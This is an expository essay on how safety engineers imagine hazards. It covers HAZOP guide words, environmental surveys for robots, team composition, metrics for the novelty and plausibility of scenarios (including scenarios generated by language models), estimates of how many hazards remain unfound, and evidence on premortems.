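A team that searches only its own description of a system can miss hazards in the system's surroundings. *Environmental Hazard Analysis* (Dogramadzi, Giannaccini and colleagues, 2014) describes six sessions in 2011 in which researchers at Bristol Robotics Laboratory applied guide words such as "omission", "commission" and "late" to the tasks of a robot waiter. The words helped them find a wide range of internal errors, but not what the robot might encounter. They needed to know this even to judge how serious the internal errors were, because a robot that crosses a room too fast might hit a chair or a child. Dogramadzi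 and colleagues warn that a set of guide words can look so complete that manufacturers believe their analysis is complete too.

Guiochet acknowledges a similar gap in HAZOP-UML. Its diagrams and tables don't explicitly include the surroundings, although a change in lighting could alter both the deviations and their consequences.

STPA can also miss hazards that depend on physical layout. According to Leveson and Thomas, a control structure doesn't usually show how close components are to one another or how a fire would spread. A diagram of commands and feedback for the Browns Ferry nuclear plant might have shown five separate cooling systems without showing that one fire could damage them all. Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025) argue more generally in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* that drawing a system boundary in advance restricts which risks and remedies analysts consider.

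Dogramadzi and colleagues suggest surveying the environment before analysing the robot's internal faults. Analysts list its features, such as floor surfaces and lighting, then the objects in it, and then the "agents", which include people, animals and other robots. Nobody can name every object in advance, so the analysts look for things that a robot would perceive as points, lines, surfaces or volumes, and ask whether each volume is fixed, movable or already moving.

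A student applied this method to a robot that guides elderly people around a care home. The list included stretchers, trolleys, full-height mirrors, recently cleaned floors, and children who play with the robot. Each of these would add to the hospital robot's description, and a team can then combine them with everything else. For instance, combining "no" with a mirror leads the team to ask whether the scanner can detect a person standing beside a mirror.

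The survey makes it harder to forget whole classes of object, but someone still has to think of the specific objects, such as a stretcher for "movable volume". Dogramadzi and colleagues note that the student compiled the list by brainstorming, without inspecting a care home, and that a commercial product would need a real visit. Participants in the method's first trials, at a 2011 workshop, said it encouraged them to consider issues they might otherwise have missed, but the trials were short and had no comparison group. Caleb-Solly and Harper have since developed the method further in *Towards an ontological framework for environmental survey hazard analysis of autonomous systems*. Other analysts have added checklists of known hazards to their guide words, and Bensaci et al. cite examples for autonomous systems and a personal mobile robot.

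### Does "other than" do any work?

The phrase "other than stopping" covers the patient who gets pulled over, but it also covers a robot that catches fire, turns round, or plays music. Since the phrase excludes so little, it seems odd to credit it with producing the patient scenario.

In *Hazard and Operability Study of Offshore Installations*, Rushton, Gowers and colleagues surveyed ten companies that operated oil and gas installations. They regard the near-complete range of deviations that HAZOP covers as one of its attractions. But some guide words have a "catch-all quality which is hard to do justice to", so how complete a study is in practice depends on the skill of the leader and the team. Even a team that considers the right deviation may fail to recognise what could cause it.

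Primatech sees the same breadth as the method's strength. It argues that applying a standard guide word to some parameter can produce any conceivable deviation, provided that people use the words creatively and don't just pick deviations from a stock list. For example, the guide word "as well as" applied to the parameter "flow" means nothing by itself, but a good team asks what else could happen while the liquid is flowing, and may realise that a chemical reaction could block the pipe.

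Primatech is right that a prompt can be useful without containing the answer, because it makes people stop at a particular pipe and ask a question they would otherwise have skipped. But in saying this, Primatech concedes the main objection. A team that knows no chemistry could read the same prompt and write "not applicable", and its worksheet would look just as complete.

One compromise is to give each guide word a narrower meaning. Guiochet's figures for a factory robot suggest that analysts can then interpret more of the resulting deviations. For a condition in a task description, "other than" meant that the robot treats a false condition as true, or a true one as false, and the analyst could interpret all 95 deviations. For the order of messages, it meant only that someone or something sends an unexpected message, and the analyst could interpret 25 of 97. When "as well as" was applied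 to the contents of a message, the analyst could interpret 2 of 71.

These counts come from one analyst, and they measure whether a deviation made sense, not whether it revealed a new hazard. Teams that use the narrower meaning can also miss hazards. A team that only swaps true and false won't think of a patient using a delivery robot as a walking frame. Most of the offshore companies kept the broad words but added their own list of prompts for each one.

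### Who should be in the room?

If so much depends on the team, who is on it matters at least as much as which guide words it uses. Primatech recommends three to eight people, most of them from the plant. It suggests including both operators and maintenance workers, and sometimes two people from the same trade, because they may do the job differently. It also recommends having someone play devil's advocate, and a senior engineer who has never worked on the process and can challenge what everyone else takes for granted.

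This advice comes from a consultancy rather than from research, but two incidents in Leveson and Thomas's handbook show the kind of knowledge a team can lack. In one, a car rental company in Washington State installed an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved while its engine was off. Ferries move cars with their engines off, so the rental cars disabled themselves during the crossing, and the ferry system came to a standstill until enough tow trucks arrived. Ferry workers could have pointed out the problem, but a rental company might not think to invite them.

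In the other incident, a Navy pilot aimed at the aircraft in front and fired a dummy missile, as the test plan required. An antenna stood between the dummy and its target, so the software launched a live missile from a better position. Apparently nobody knew the software could make this substitution. An operator might not have helped, because the missing knowledge was about the software.

The hospital scenarios also depend on what particular people know. The engineer who wrote the software knows that it ignores close objects, and nurses know how they take things off a trolley. A porter can describe what happens in the corridor when a patient needs urgent surgery. Maintenance workers are especially worth inviting, because evaluators in the Finnish study of process plants thought formal methods would often miss maintenance errors.

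Dogramadzi and colleagues noted that some entries in the care home worksheets seemed to rest on assumptions that an expert in the field might challenge. They attributed this to one student having done the study rather than a design team.

Guiochet nevertheless argues that a single analyst can do most of the analysis. Engineers and doctors help draw or check the diagrams, so the diagrams already contain their knowledge, and the analyst keeps a list of assumptions for them to confirm. This takes less of everyone's time than weeks of group meetings. But it works only for knowledge that someone thought to put in the diagrams, and people tend to leave out what seems too obvious to mention.

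Past incidents and everyday operating experience can supply causes that nobody present would think of. Rushton and colleagues found that companies that had done a HAZOP on an installation already in operation were generally convinced of the method's benefits. By then the team knows the actual layout, has a better idea of practical details such as which parts tend to get blocked, and is more likely to spot a single cause that affects several systems. In *Process hazard analysis, hazard identification and scenario definition*, Cameron, Mannan and colleagues (2017) list the quality of human imagination among HAZOP's persistent challenges and show how experience and historical data can help.

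A clean operating record is weak evidence that a plant has no serious design faults. Rushton and colleagues argue that years of operation will expose minor faults but cannot be relied on to expose a defect in an emergency shutdown device, which must fail so rarely that about fifteen years without trouble prove very little. They were responding to companies that saw little point in a late HAZOP because they thought operation would already have exposed the design faults.

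Hazard studies are slow and can tire even a well-chosen team. A HAZOP team often meets the same scenario several times by different routes. This gives it another chance to notice a hazard, but Rushton and colleagues observe that the repetition can become tedious and make people less interested in proposing causes. Primatech estimates two to four hours for a node of medium complexity, so a plant with fifty such nodes would need 100 to 200 hours of meetings. STPA is also slow and requires expertise that most software developers lack, which is why Hong and colleagues want language models to do part of the work.

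## How can we tell whether an invented scenario is new, plausible and useful?

A team may invent hundreds of scenarios but have time to test only a few. It wants scenarios that are new to the existing analysis, could really happen, and would lead to a safer design. Engineers can judge these qualities by reading the list, but this is slow, and such judgments can be wrong, as when the FAA dismissed suicide hijacking. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to measure each quality.

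### Distance from known scenarios

One way to measure novelty is to calculate how far a new scenario is from a reference set of known ones. Hubert, Elghazaly and Frank (2025) did this for driving scenes in *Driving scenario generation and evaluation using a structured layer representation*. They started with ten real videos and had a language model (an AI system trained to predict text) that could also process video describe each one in five layers: the road, the structures around it, temporary changes to either, moving objects, and conditions such as the weather. The model then rewrote one layer at a time to make the scene unusual. Each experiment produced 500 new descriptions.

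Hubert and colleagues compared descriptions by turning each into an embedding, a list of numbers that another model computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. The cosine similarity of two embeddings is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular. A new scene's originality score is its similarity to the *nearest* reference scene, so a lower score means a more original scene.

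An earlier method compared each new scene with the *farthest* reference scene instead of the nearest. Suppose the reference set contains a motorway at noon and an alley at night, and the "new" scene is an exact copy of the motorway. Its similarity to the nearest scene is 1, which shows it is a copy, but its similarity to the farthest might be 0.75, which would make it look fairly original.

The scores are still hard to interpret. No two descriptions in these experiments had a similarity below 0.7, so most of the scale went unused. Wording also affects the scores. The model's scenes scored as less diverse when it had to fill in a rigid template than when it had looser instructions, possibly because every description repeated the template's text.

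Hubert and colleagues also compared scenes by the number of objects of each type, ignoring the wording. But the model tended to group objects, so that four cars could become a single entry for "a mix of sedans and SUVs". If a street with four cars and one pedestrian is described again with the cars grouped, the counts change from (4, 1) to (1, 1), and the cosine similarity between the two descriptions is 5/√34, or about 0.86. The invented scenes averaged 0.85 on this measure when the model rewrote the moving objects. The regrouped street would therefore look about as original as a typical invented scene, although nothing on it has changed.

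Lists of hazards have the same problem. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) collects the risks that developers mention in the documentation of AI models. A program removed entries that resembled each other in both spelling and embedding. The researchers then cut the remaining 3,588 to 2,863 by hand, so about a fifth of the risks that the program had counted as distinct did not need separate entries.

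Hazards with similar wording can also be different. *Measuring Hazard Identification* (Caseley, Guerra and Froome, 2006) compared the hazard lists of two contractors competing to supply equipment for a British military vehicle. One listed "Exposure to excessive noise" and the other "High audible noise level". The second could also mean that an enemy hears the noise and finds the vehicle, but an auditor would naturally match the two entries.

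Comparing the causes and harms of scenarios is a better test of novelty than comparing their wording. The AI Incident Database, a public record of harm involving AI, treats an event as a variant of a known incident if it has similar causes, harms and system characteristics, according to *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (2025). By this standard, a taller pedestrian stepping out of the same portable toilet is a variant, but a toppled toilet with someone inside is a new scenario. A person still has to decide how similar two events must be to count as variants.

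The reference set matters even more than the formula. A scene that differs from all ten of Hubert and colleagues' videos could already be on a carmaker's hazard list, so the system's own safety analysis is a better reference set.

### Could it really happen?

In *Traceable LLM-Generated Hazard Scenarios for Operational Safety Analysis of Aviation Systems*, Mascia, Pietrantuono and colleagues (2026) judge a scenario's plausibility by looking for precedents in reports that pilots, air traffic controllers and others have sent to NASA. Given a scenario with several causes and one outcome, they check whether each cause, each pair of causes, and so on up to the full set, appears in the reports with that outcome. For each size of combination, they calculate the fraction that has a precedent, then add up the fractions.

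Suppose that in a scenario, icing and a distracted crew cause a flight to divert. If past reports connect each cause with a diversion, but never both together, the score is 2/2 + 0/1 = 1, out of a possible 2. If no report connects distraction with a diversion, the score drops to 1/2 + 0/1 = 0.5. A recombination of known causes can therefore score fairly well, while an extension loses marks because its new element has no precedent.

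Mascia and colleagues also measure how far each scenario is from the most similar of 1,993 real reports that they had set aside. Hubert and colleagues use nearly the same measurement for novelty, so a scenario that closely resembles a past case counts as realistic in one study and unoriginal in the other. Neither measurement is therefore enough to establish that a scenario is both new and plausible. Mascia and colleagues acknowledge that an event unlike any in their data may still be plausible, and suggest that expert ratings could identify such cases. They also note that volunteers submit the reports, which mostly describe events that people survived, so catastrophes are under-represented.

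**Expert ratings.** A panel of experts can accept a scenario that has no precedent, and the torpedo fuse experiment in the next section relies on panel scores. But experts disagree. At the end of Caseley and colleagues' study, the two military contractors had 35 hazards in common but gave the same severity rating to only 23. One contractor rated two of the hazards differently from the other by the full range, with one rating negligible and the other catastrophic in each case. Some of the disagreement was legitimate, because one design used more toxic materials. Experts may also accept a well-written story without checking the physics.

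Researchers have begun to use language models as raters. In *SAFARI*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had a language model score descriptions of car hazards by comparing them with an expert's answer. On a sample of 180 outputs, its scores agreed closely with those of certified safety engineers, with rank correlations between 0.81 and 0.95. This method works well for checking whether a model can reproduce an expert's analysis, but poorly for recognising a hazard that the expert missed, because the expert's answer contains nothing that matches it.

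Physical checks, such as a limit on running speed, can rule out a pedestrian running at 80 km/h. *ICAT* (2026) describes a stricter approach, which bases every test case on a documented source and does not accept a language model's free-form reasoning about physics as evidence. Of its 350 source entries, 42 come from incident reports and 308 from standards and guidance. A safety rule can be turned into a scenario by inverting it. For example, a rule to unplug a machine before cleaning it becomes a scenario in which someone cleans it while it is plugged in. Physical checks still let through scenarios in which people behave absurdly, such as twenty pedestrians lying in a row across a motorway, and requiring documented sources excludes dangers that nobody has written about.

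Engineers can run the scenario in simulation and see how close it comes to an accident. Gao, Piccinini and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation Models in Autonomous Driving*, mention time to collision and required deceleration as common indicators of risk. If a car is 20 metres from an obstacle and closing at 10 metres per second, it has 2 seconds left and must brake at 2.5 metres per second squared. These indicators measure danger but not plausibility, so the scenario with the impossible sprinter would score very well.

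A simulation also includes only the physics its builders put in. If the hospital robot's simulator gives every floor the grip of a dry one, the robot will pass the mopped-floor test it would fail in a real corridor. And the simulator may not reproduce the scenario the team described. When Hubert and colleagues had an AI model turn one of their descriptions into video, the video showed a truck overtaking the car on the left instead of being in front of it.

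### Does it change anything?

A new and plausible scenario can still be useless for testing. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) includes a "correct but useless" category for machine-written hazard analysis, between incorrect and useful.

Vague scenarios are the easiest to discard. Rao and colleagues found developers warning that a model "makes mistakes", which doesn't give a tester a specific situation to stage. They recommend that any description of a risk include at least the situation in which the harm might occur.

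The obvious test of a specific scenario is whether it makes the system fail. If it does, engineers still have to check that the fault is in the system and not in the simulator. If the system passes, the team has probably learned only a little about the design.

A scenario can also be useful without a failed test, if it leads to a change in the design or in the conditions of use. Guiochet's scenario of a battery running out while a patient is being lifted led to a recommendation without the failure having to occur. In Caseley and colleagues' study, the defence ministry told the winning contractor about some hazards it might have missed. A team could count how many scenarios expose a fault and how many lead to a change. These counts would show the value of the exercise better than the total number of scenarios.

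### Hiding real incidents

Researchers can use real incidents to check invented scenarios without relying on opinions of what is plausible. In a retrospective test, they choose a date, describe the system as it was then, and ask people or a program to list hazards. They then count how many incidents after that date appear on the list.

According to Caseley and colleagues, Suokas proposed a similar fraction in 1985 as a measure of a method's validity and obtained 71% for HAZOP. Suokas and Pyy later reported 55%, but that figure pooled four methods. Caseley and colleagues warn that a system's accidents may not reveal every hazard before the system reaches the end of its life. A hazard that matches no incident may therefore still be real.

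The result also depends on how loosely the researchers count matches and how long the lists are. "Something goes wrong in traffic" would match almost any robotaxi incident, and a list of 10,000 hazards will probably match more incidents than a list of 50. A fair comparison needs lists of equal length and a rule set in advance for how specific a match must be.

Rao and colleagues compared broad categories of risk and found that malicious use made up over 22% of the incidents in the AI Incident Database, but only 17% of the risks that researchers had listed and 4% of those that developers had. The comparison suggests where experts pay too little attention, but it can't show whether anyone foresaw a particular scam. The database also relies on news reports, which tend to miss slow harms such as rising inequality.

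It is also hard to tell whether a language model has invented a scenario or repeated one from its training data. If someone asks a current model what could go wrong with robotaxis, it may well suggest a citywide blackout, but its training data probably includes reports of the San Francisco blackout in December 2025.

Telling the model to ignore what it knows does not solve this. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026), a study of forecasting questions, found that a model's predictions may still benefit from knowing about later events even when it avoids mentioning them.

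A more reliable test uses only incidents that happened after the model's training data ends. *WorldReasoner* (2026), another test of forecasting, applies this rule separately to each model, because models have different cutoffs. Models did worse on questions from after their cutoffs, which suggests that some of their success on earlier questions came from memory.

But a developer's stated cutoff date doesn't guarantee that a model hasn't seen later information. *OracleProto* (2026) cites evidence that a model's effective cutoff varies by topic. Web search can also reveal the answer, even with a date filter. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026) reports an audit of Google's and DuckDuckGo's filters on about 390 questions, which found widespread leakage of later information.

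The wording of a question can reveal part of the answer. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that questions written from later news reports differ from the ones people would have asked at the time. A researcher who knows about the blackout might ask what could go wrong at traffic lights, which reveals where the failure happened. Asking about the whole system is safer. The researcher should also check whether anyone had discussed the hazard before the cutoff, because a recent incident can have a long-known cause.

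The cleanest test is to seal a list of invented scenarios today and compare it with the incidents that follow, because neither people nor machines can have read about those incidents already. But the rarest hazards may take decades to appear, and engineers need results sooner.

### How many hazards are left?

Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, tagging them, putting them back, and counting how many fish in the next catch have tags. Safety engineers can estimate the number of hazards in a similar way, by having two teams look for them independently and counting how many hazards both teams find.

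Suppose one team lists 20 hazards and the other 15, with 10 in common. The second team found 10 of the first team's 20, or half. If it found half of all the hazards, its 15 imply a total of 30:

20 × 15 / 10 = 30

Together, the teams have found 20 + 15 − 10 = 25 different hazards, which leaves 5 of the estimated 30 unfound. *Inferring the size of the causal universe* (2018) notes that this simple estimate is biased for small samples and mentions several corrections. One of them, the Chapman estimator, gives a total of 29.5, so the correction makes little difference here.

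Caseley and colleagues applied the method to their two contractors, once in the middle of the project's assessment phase and once at the end.

| | Contractor 1 | Contractor 2 | In common | Found in total | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle | 45 | 33 | 22 | 56 | 67.5 |
| End | 40 | 41 | 35 | 46 | 46.9 |

By the end, the estimated number of hazards still to be found was less than one. Even so, one team had missed excessive vibration and the other inadequate ventilation. The estimate also depends heavily on which hazards are counted as matches. If a stricter auditor had accepted 30 matches instead of 35, the estimated total would have been about 55 hazards, with 51 found and nearly 4 missing.

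Shared blind spots are a more serious problem, and they make the estimate too low. In the example of the teams that found 20 and 15 hazards, the plant might really have 40, ten of which involve a pipe missing from the drawing both teams used. Neither team can find those ten, so the lists overlap exactly as before and the estimate is still 30, but 15 hazards remain unfound instead of 5. The estimate is also too low if some hazards are much easier to find than others, because both teams list the easy ones and the overlap grows.

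Agreement between similar teams is weak evidence that they have found everything. Process Improvement Institute, a consultancy, had pairs of equivalent expert teams carry out separate HAZOPs on the same plant units. Their findings overlapped by 80%, and each team missed 5% of the major scenarios that the other found. Those are good results, but teams with the same training and method probably also overlook some of the same things. Teams with different expertise, such as nurses and programmers, might produce lists that overlap less. An estimate of missed scenarios based on that overlap could then be too high, which is safer than one that is too low.

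A different method, the Good-Turing estimate, estimates the chance that the next observation will be of a kind not seen before. It divides the number of kinds seen exactly once by the total number of observations. Alan Turing developed it while breaking German codes in the Second World War, and the statistician I. J. Good published it.

Suppose the hospital robot has made 50 unexpected stops. Wet floors caused 20, trolleys 15, mirrors 10 and children 3, and a balloon and a dropped blanket caused one each. Two causes have appeared only once, so the chance that the next unexpected stop has a new cause is about 2/50, or 4%. If the robot stops unexpectedly once in every 100 trips, it will meet a new cause about once in 2,500 trips.

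In *Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect*, Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026) propose using this figure to decide when software is ready for release. They call it a conservative upper bound, but that is true only on average. In their simulation with 20 equally common bugs and 25 observations, the estimate averaged 29.3% and the true chance averaged 27.7%. The estimate was at least as high as the true chance in only 53% of runs.

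The observations must also be real encounters. A hazard list normally includes each hazard only once, so the formula gives a meaningless 100%. If a computer generates scenarios at random, as in the software testing that *STADS* (2018) describes, the estimate gives the chance that the *next generated scenario* will be new, which may have little to do with what happens on the road. The estimate also ignores severity, so the robot's unknown 4% could be as minor as another balloon or as serious as a flight of stairs.

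### The heavy tail objection

Philip Koopman's work on self-driving cars suggests a reason to doubt that inventing scenarios one at a time can make a system much safer. Suppose there are a million different hazards, and a car meets each one once in a trillion miles. Together they occur once in a million miles:

1,000,000 × 1/1,000,000,000,000 = 1/1,000,000

A team that invents a thousand of these scenarios and fixes every one has removed only 0.1% of the hazards, so the car now meets one every 1.001 million miles.

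Koopman (2018), in *Software Risk and Autonomy*, compares two cases of road testing. In both, a car meets an unsafe surprise about once in a million miles. In the first, there are 100 kinds of surprise, each occurring once in 100 million miles. A billion miles of testing will reveal each kind about ten times, and with luck the engineers can fix them all. In the second, there are 100,000 kinds, each occurring once in 100 billion miles. The same testing reveals only 1% of them, and fixing those raises the average distance between surprises to just 1.01 million miles. Testing on tracks and in simulators doesn't solve the problem, because it covers only what someone has thought of.

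Koopman described the real world as "heavy tail" with a question mark, and a Good-Turing estimate could help to show whether that description is right. After a billion miles in the first case, hardly any kind of surprise would have appeared exactly once. In the second, about 990 of the 1,000 surprises would be of a kind seen only once, so the next surprise would have about a 99% chance of being new. A company that logs its surprises carefully could see which case its own record resembles more.

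The main reply is that one scenario can represent a whole class of hazards. The arithmetic above assumes that each fix removes a single hazard. If each of the thousand fixes removed 500 related hazards, half of the million would be gone, and the car would meet one every two million miles. Koopman partly agreed in *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018). He wrote that hypothesising classes of unusual situations will help, but that cars will also need to detect surprises so that they can stay safe in situations they haven't seen before.

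The value of an invented scenario depends largely on how far its fix generalises. Some fixes clearly cover a whole class of scenarios, as keeping robotaxis off fast roads that may flood deals with every depth of water. Retraining the driving software is less certain to cover a whole class. Koopman points to a March 2026 report in *Wired* about a school district that tried without success to help train Waymo's cars to stop for school buses. The engineers knew about the hazard and had plenty of examples, but the fix still didn't cover the cases it was meant for.

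Engineers can test whether a fix covers a whole class of hazards by holding back some members of the class. Suppose a team invents the toppled toilet with a person inside, and changes the software so that the car avoids it. The team can then test the car on hazards it didn't use to develop the fix, such as a collapsed tent and an overturned wheelie bin, each with a dummy inside. If the car avoids those too, the team has some reason to think the fix works for the class and not only for the toilet.

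## Can people be taught to imagine hazards better?

How well guide words work depends on the people using them, so training those people seems an obvious way to get better scenarios. A prompt may help someone list more hazards while they follow it, but training should still help a month later, on a different system, without a prompt. Most experiments have tested people while they had a prompt, and many of these concern the premortem.

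### How a premortem works

In a premortem, a team imagines that its plan has already failed. Klein's *Performing a Project Premortem* (2007), a short article for business managers, made the technique widely known. The Energy Facility Contractors Group (EFCOG), whose members run sites for the US Department of Energy, gives a more detailed version with nearly the same steps in *Use of Premortem Technique in Risk Identification* (2017).

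1. The leader explains the plan. EFCOG includes the start of operations, so that people also think about what could go wrong in use.
2. The leader announces that the project has failed spectacularly. In EFCOG's version, the failure is so bad that former teammates avoid eye contact in the street.
3. Everyone writes down reasons for the failure, alone and in silence. Klein allows a few minutes and EFCOG up to 20.
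4. Each person in turn reads out one reason that nobody has mentioned yet, and the rounds continue until the lists run out.
5. The project manager or the whole team looks for ways to prevent these failures.

In a blog post for the research organisation MITRE, McDermott (2023) recommends pressing people for answers more specific than "budget, time, or management". At the end, everyone gets two minutes to write down what they could personally do to make a fiasco less likely.

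The leader could announce that the hospital has scrapped its robot after it injured a patient. Someone might then write that the night staff had taped over the scanner because the robot kept stopping for curtains. A HAZOP team could reach the same scenario from the guide word "no", but only if a member suggested that colleagues would disable a safety device. Klein thinks people often keep such doubts to themselves while planning a project. Once the leader has announced the failure, their task is to find who or what was to blame.

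One of Klein's examples suggests that getting people to speak up may matter more than imagination. During a premortem on software for military planners, a man who had said nothing in a long kickoff meeting pointed out that the program would take hours to run on some of the laptops in the field. The developers already had a much faster shortcut but had been reluctant to mention it. The premortem got people to say what they already knew, which is useful but different from inventing an unforeseen hazard.

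### Thirty per cent more of what?

Klein supports the method with a 1989 experiment by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington. According to Klein, they found that imagining an event has already occurred makes people 30% better able to "correctly identify" reasons for future outcomes.

Klein's article overstates what Mitchell and colleagues found, as Collins points out in *The premortem*. In their study, people who treated an outcome as certain gave about 30% more reasons for it than people who considered that it might happen. Mitchell and colleagues didn't assess whether the reasons were any good. EFCOG, relying on Klein's article, then described the finding as an increase of up to 30% in the ability to identify risks.

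Thirteen reasons are better than ten only if at least one of the extra three describes something possible and harmful that is missing from the analysis. An experiment that only counts reasons doesn't measure whether any of them do.

### The torpedo fuse

In *How to Catch a Black Swan*, Gallop looked at quality as well. "Black swans" are risks that are hard to predict and potentially catastrophic. Gallop also published the experiment in a 2016 article with Willy and Bischoff, and Collins describes how it worked.

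The participants were 101 experienced programme managers and engineers, randomly assigned to teams of four to six. Each team learned either brainstorming or the premortem, and then received the same plan for upgrading a torpedo. The torpedo had a contact fuse, which detonates the charge on impact, and the plan would add a proximity fuse, which detonates it near the target. The teams had 45 minutes to identify risks and recommend changes.

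A panel of senior faculty members then rated the teams' risks for creativity and plausibility, and their changes for creativity and usefulness, without knowing which technique each team had used. An item had to score above 70 on both scales to count as a quality risk or a quality change. The scenario came from a real project in which some serious risks were missed, so the panel also checked which teams had found them.

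The premortem teams identified significantly more quality risks, proposed more effective changes, and were better at finding the risks that the real project had missed. Gallop reports that the premortem did better in three of the hypothesis tests.

This is the most relevant experiment on the premortem for finding unanticipated hazards. The participants were experienced professionals, and the risks missed in the real project provide a retrospective test that depends less on the panel's judgment. Both groups also had the same amount of time, which makes the comparison useful to teams with limited time. But 101 people in teams of four to six make only 17 to 25 teams. If Gallop split them evenly, each technique had about a dozen teams at most, and they all worked on one case. A premortem might do less well on a plan with different kinds of dangers.

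### Would people do better alone?

The experiment also doesn't show which part of the premortem helped. Gallop's explanation is that declaring the project a failure makes it safe to criticise other people's ideas and question assumptions. The silent writing could also have helped.

People who brainstorm in a group tend to produce fewer unique ideas than the same number of people working alone, according to a 1991 meta-analysis by Mullen, Johnson and Salas, cited in *Premortem* (Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott, 2020). Researchers measure this by combining the lists of, for example, four people who worked separately, removing the repeats, and comparing the result with the output of a real group of four. In 1987, Michael Diehl and Wolfgang Stroebe traced much of the loss to people having to take turns talking. While the others wait, they may forget an idea or decide that it isn't worth mentioning.

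A premortem avoids most of this problem because people finish their lists before anyone speaks. EFCOG similarly explains that without the silence, the most vocal members dominate and the rest follow them. So brainstormers might have done just as well on the torpedo if they had spent the first few minutes silently writing answers to the ordinary question, "What could go wrong?" To test this, an experimenter would have to let both groups write in silence and vary only whether they assume the plan has failed.

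Keysor and colleagues compared solo premortems with group premortems among 43 students and found no significant difference in their confidence in a plan or their understanding of it. They conclude that working in a group did no harm, but with so few students they could easily have missed a moderate difference. For the plan, students imagined an email from the university's IT department that mentioned a possible security breach and gave them five days to change their password or lose network access. A student who was good at imagining hazards might suspect a scam, but the experiment measured confidence and understanding, so it doesn't show whether a premortem led anyone to suspect this.

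Hazards may also be an exception to the rule that people list more ideas alone. To foresee the sheet hanging over the hospital robot's scanner, a team needs both an engineer's knowledge of the software and a porter's knowledge of the load. The two might work out the accident together if the porter read "a sheet fell off" aloud to the engineer, so there is good reason to follow the silent writing with a discussion.

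### Other ways to imagine the worst

Brainstorming may also be an easy method for the premortem to beat, because it doesn't require people to picture a disaster. The premortem's advantage is less clear over worst-case exercises, which do require this.

In one experiment, 72 people from university organisations evaluated their group's plan for an engineering task. Those who did a premortem and those who considered the worst case produced similar numbers of reasons and solutions, with no statistically significant difference. In a further experiment, 82 people worked face to face on a complex, unfamiliar plan, and the premortem did produce more reasons. Groups also produced more solutions than individuals, which fits EFCOG's practice of finding risks in silence and discussing the remedies together.

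In both experiments, the two exercises led people to give different kinds of reasons. This difference may be more useful to a safety team than the number of reasons, because if one prompt leads people to causes that another tends to miss, the team can use both.

*Premortem light* (2016) describes an experiment that tested whether a premortem also improves a team's performance. Working in small teams, 48 members of a university's officer training corps tackled six unfamiliar field challenges. Each team used a shortened premortem for half of the challenges and its usual way of checking a plan for the other half. With the premortem, the teams made better plans and fewer errors, were less likely to fixate on one approach, and took no longer overall. Results for 52 cadets, apparently from the same experiment, show the same pattern.

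The cadets' errors are better evidence than a count of reasons, because a team can't reduce its errors by padding a list. But a cadet who breaks a rule on an obstacle finds out within minutes, whereas the designers of a hospital robot may wait years to learn that their premortem missed something.

### Eight years at a nuclear site

Most of EFCOG's evidence comes from Savannah River, a nuclear site in South Carolina that began using premortems shortly after Klein's article appeared. EFCOG analysed 39 of them, which took about three hours each and identified 1,232 risks in total. Each premortem identified between 11 and 60 risks, with an average of 32.

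For projects that had gone on to a fuller review, EFCOG checked where the 425 risks in the official list had come from. Premortems had identified 313 of them. The other 112 (26%) came from later reviews in which people went through each project activity, such as design or construction, often with lists of topics to consider.

EFCOG concludes that the premortem finds risks far more efficiently than other techniques. These figures can't establish that, because the premortem always came first. The first method used finds the easy risks, and the later reviews could add only what the premortem had missed. If the site had reversed the order, the reviews might have accounted for three quarters of the list. Many of the entries were also presumably threats to the budget or the schedule, since the lists covered project risks, not hazards.

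The 112 risks found in the later reviews were split between severe and minor in similar proportions to the premortem's, so a team that had stopped after its premortem would have missed some serious risks. EFCOG suggests that the reviews found these risks because people knew more about the project by then, or because the lists of topics helped them focus.

### Confidence, blame and action

Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010) measured how a premortem affects people's confidence by asking 178 students to evaluate a lockdown plan for an H1N1 flu outbreak. Collins reports that imagining the plan had failed reduced the students' confidence about twice as much as listing pros and cons, or cons alone. When the students then thought of solutions, confidence recovered most in the premortem group.

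Lowering people's confidence is useful if they start out overconfident, as planners often do. But the experiment doesn't show that the students' confidence became more accurate, since nobody carried out the plan. People can also lose confidence in a plan without thinking of any new way it could fail. The inventor of the method helped run the study, so independent results deserve more weight.

*Problems with Premortems*, by Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer, reports three preregistered studies and a pilot, with 2,345 participants in all. Participants predicted basketball or fantasy football results, set themselves health goals, or solved anagrams. Some did a premortem on their own prediction or goal, while others imagined success, imagined an outcome that could be good or bad, or were not asked to imagine anything.

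The premortem again reduced confidence, especially compared with imagining success. But it made people more likely to blame things outside their control, such as the weather or bad luck, than their own skill or effort. They were no more likely than the others to do anything to improve their results.

Looking for outside causes is partly useful to a safety team, since it may reveal hazards such as the wet floor. But a tester cannot stage "bad luck", and an engineer who blames the weather may overlook a mistake in the braking software. McDermott's closing question, about what each person could do, might counteract this tendency, but that would need testing too. The participants were also judging their own chances, and people may be less defensive about a machine that somebody else designed.

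Listing hazards doesn't guarantee that people will act on them. In *Premortems in Game Development Teams*, Roose, Lehman and Veinott (2023) followed ten teams that did a premortem early in a year-long project to build a computer game. The teams came up with an average of 17.8 reasons for failure and 16.7 remedies. One of the main worries was that the games were too complex, with too many levels or branching paths, but surprisingly few teams then scaled back their designs.

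### Does creativity training work?

Creativity courses are meant to have a more lasting effect than a premortem. Scott, Leritz and Mumford reviewed 70 studies in *The Effectiveness of Creativity Training* (2004) and concluded that well-designed programmes typically improve performance, and that the gains generalise across settings, groups of people and measures of creativity.

A much larger review is less encouraging. Sio and Lortie-Forgues (2024), in *The Impact of Creativity Training on Creative Performance*, combined 169 studies from five decades. At first they found an average gain of 0.53 standard deviations, which would put the average trained person ahead of about 70% of untrained people. (With no effect, the figure would be 50%.)

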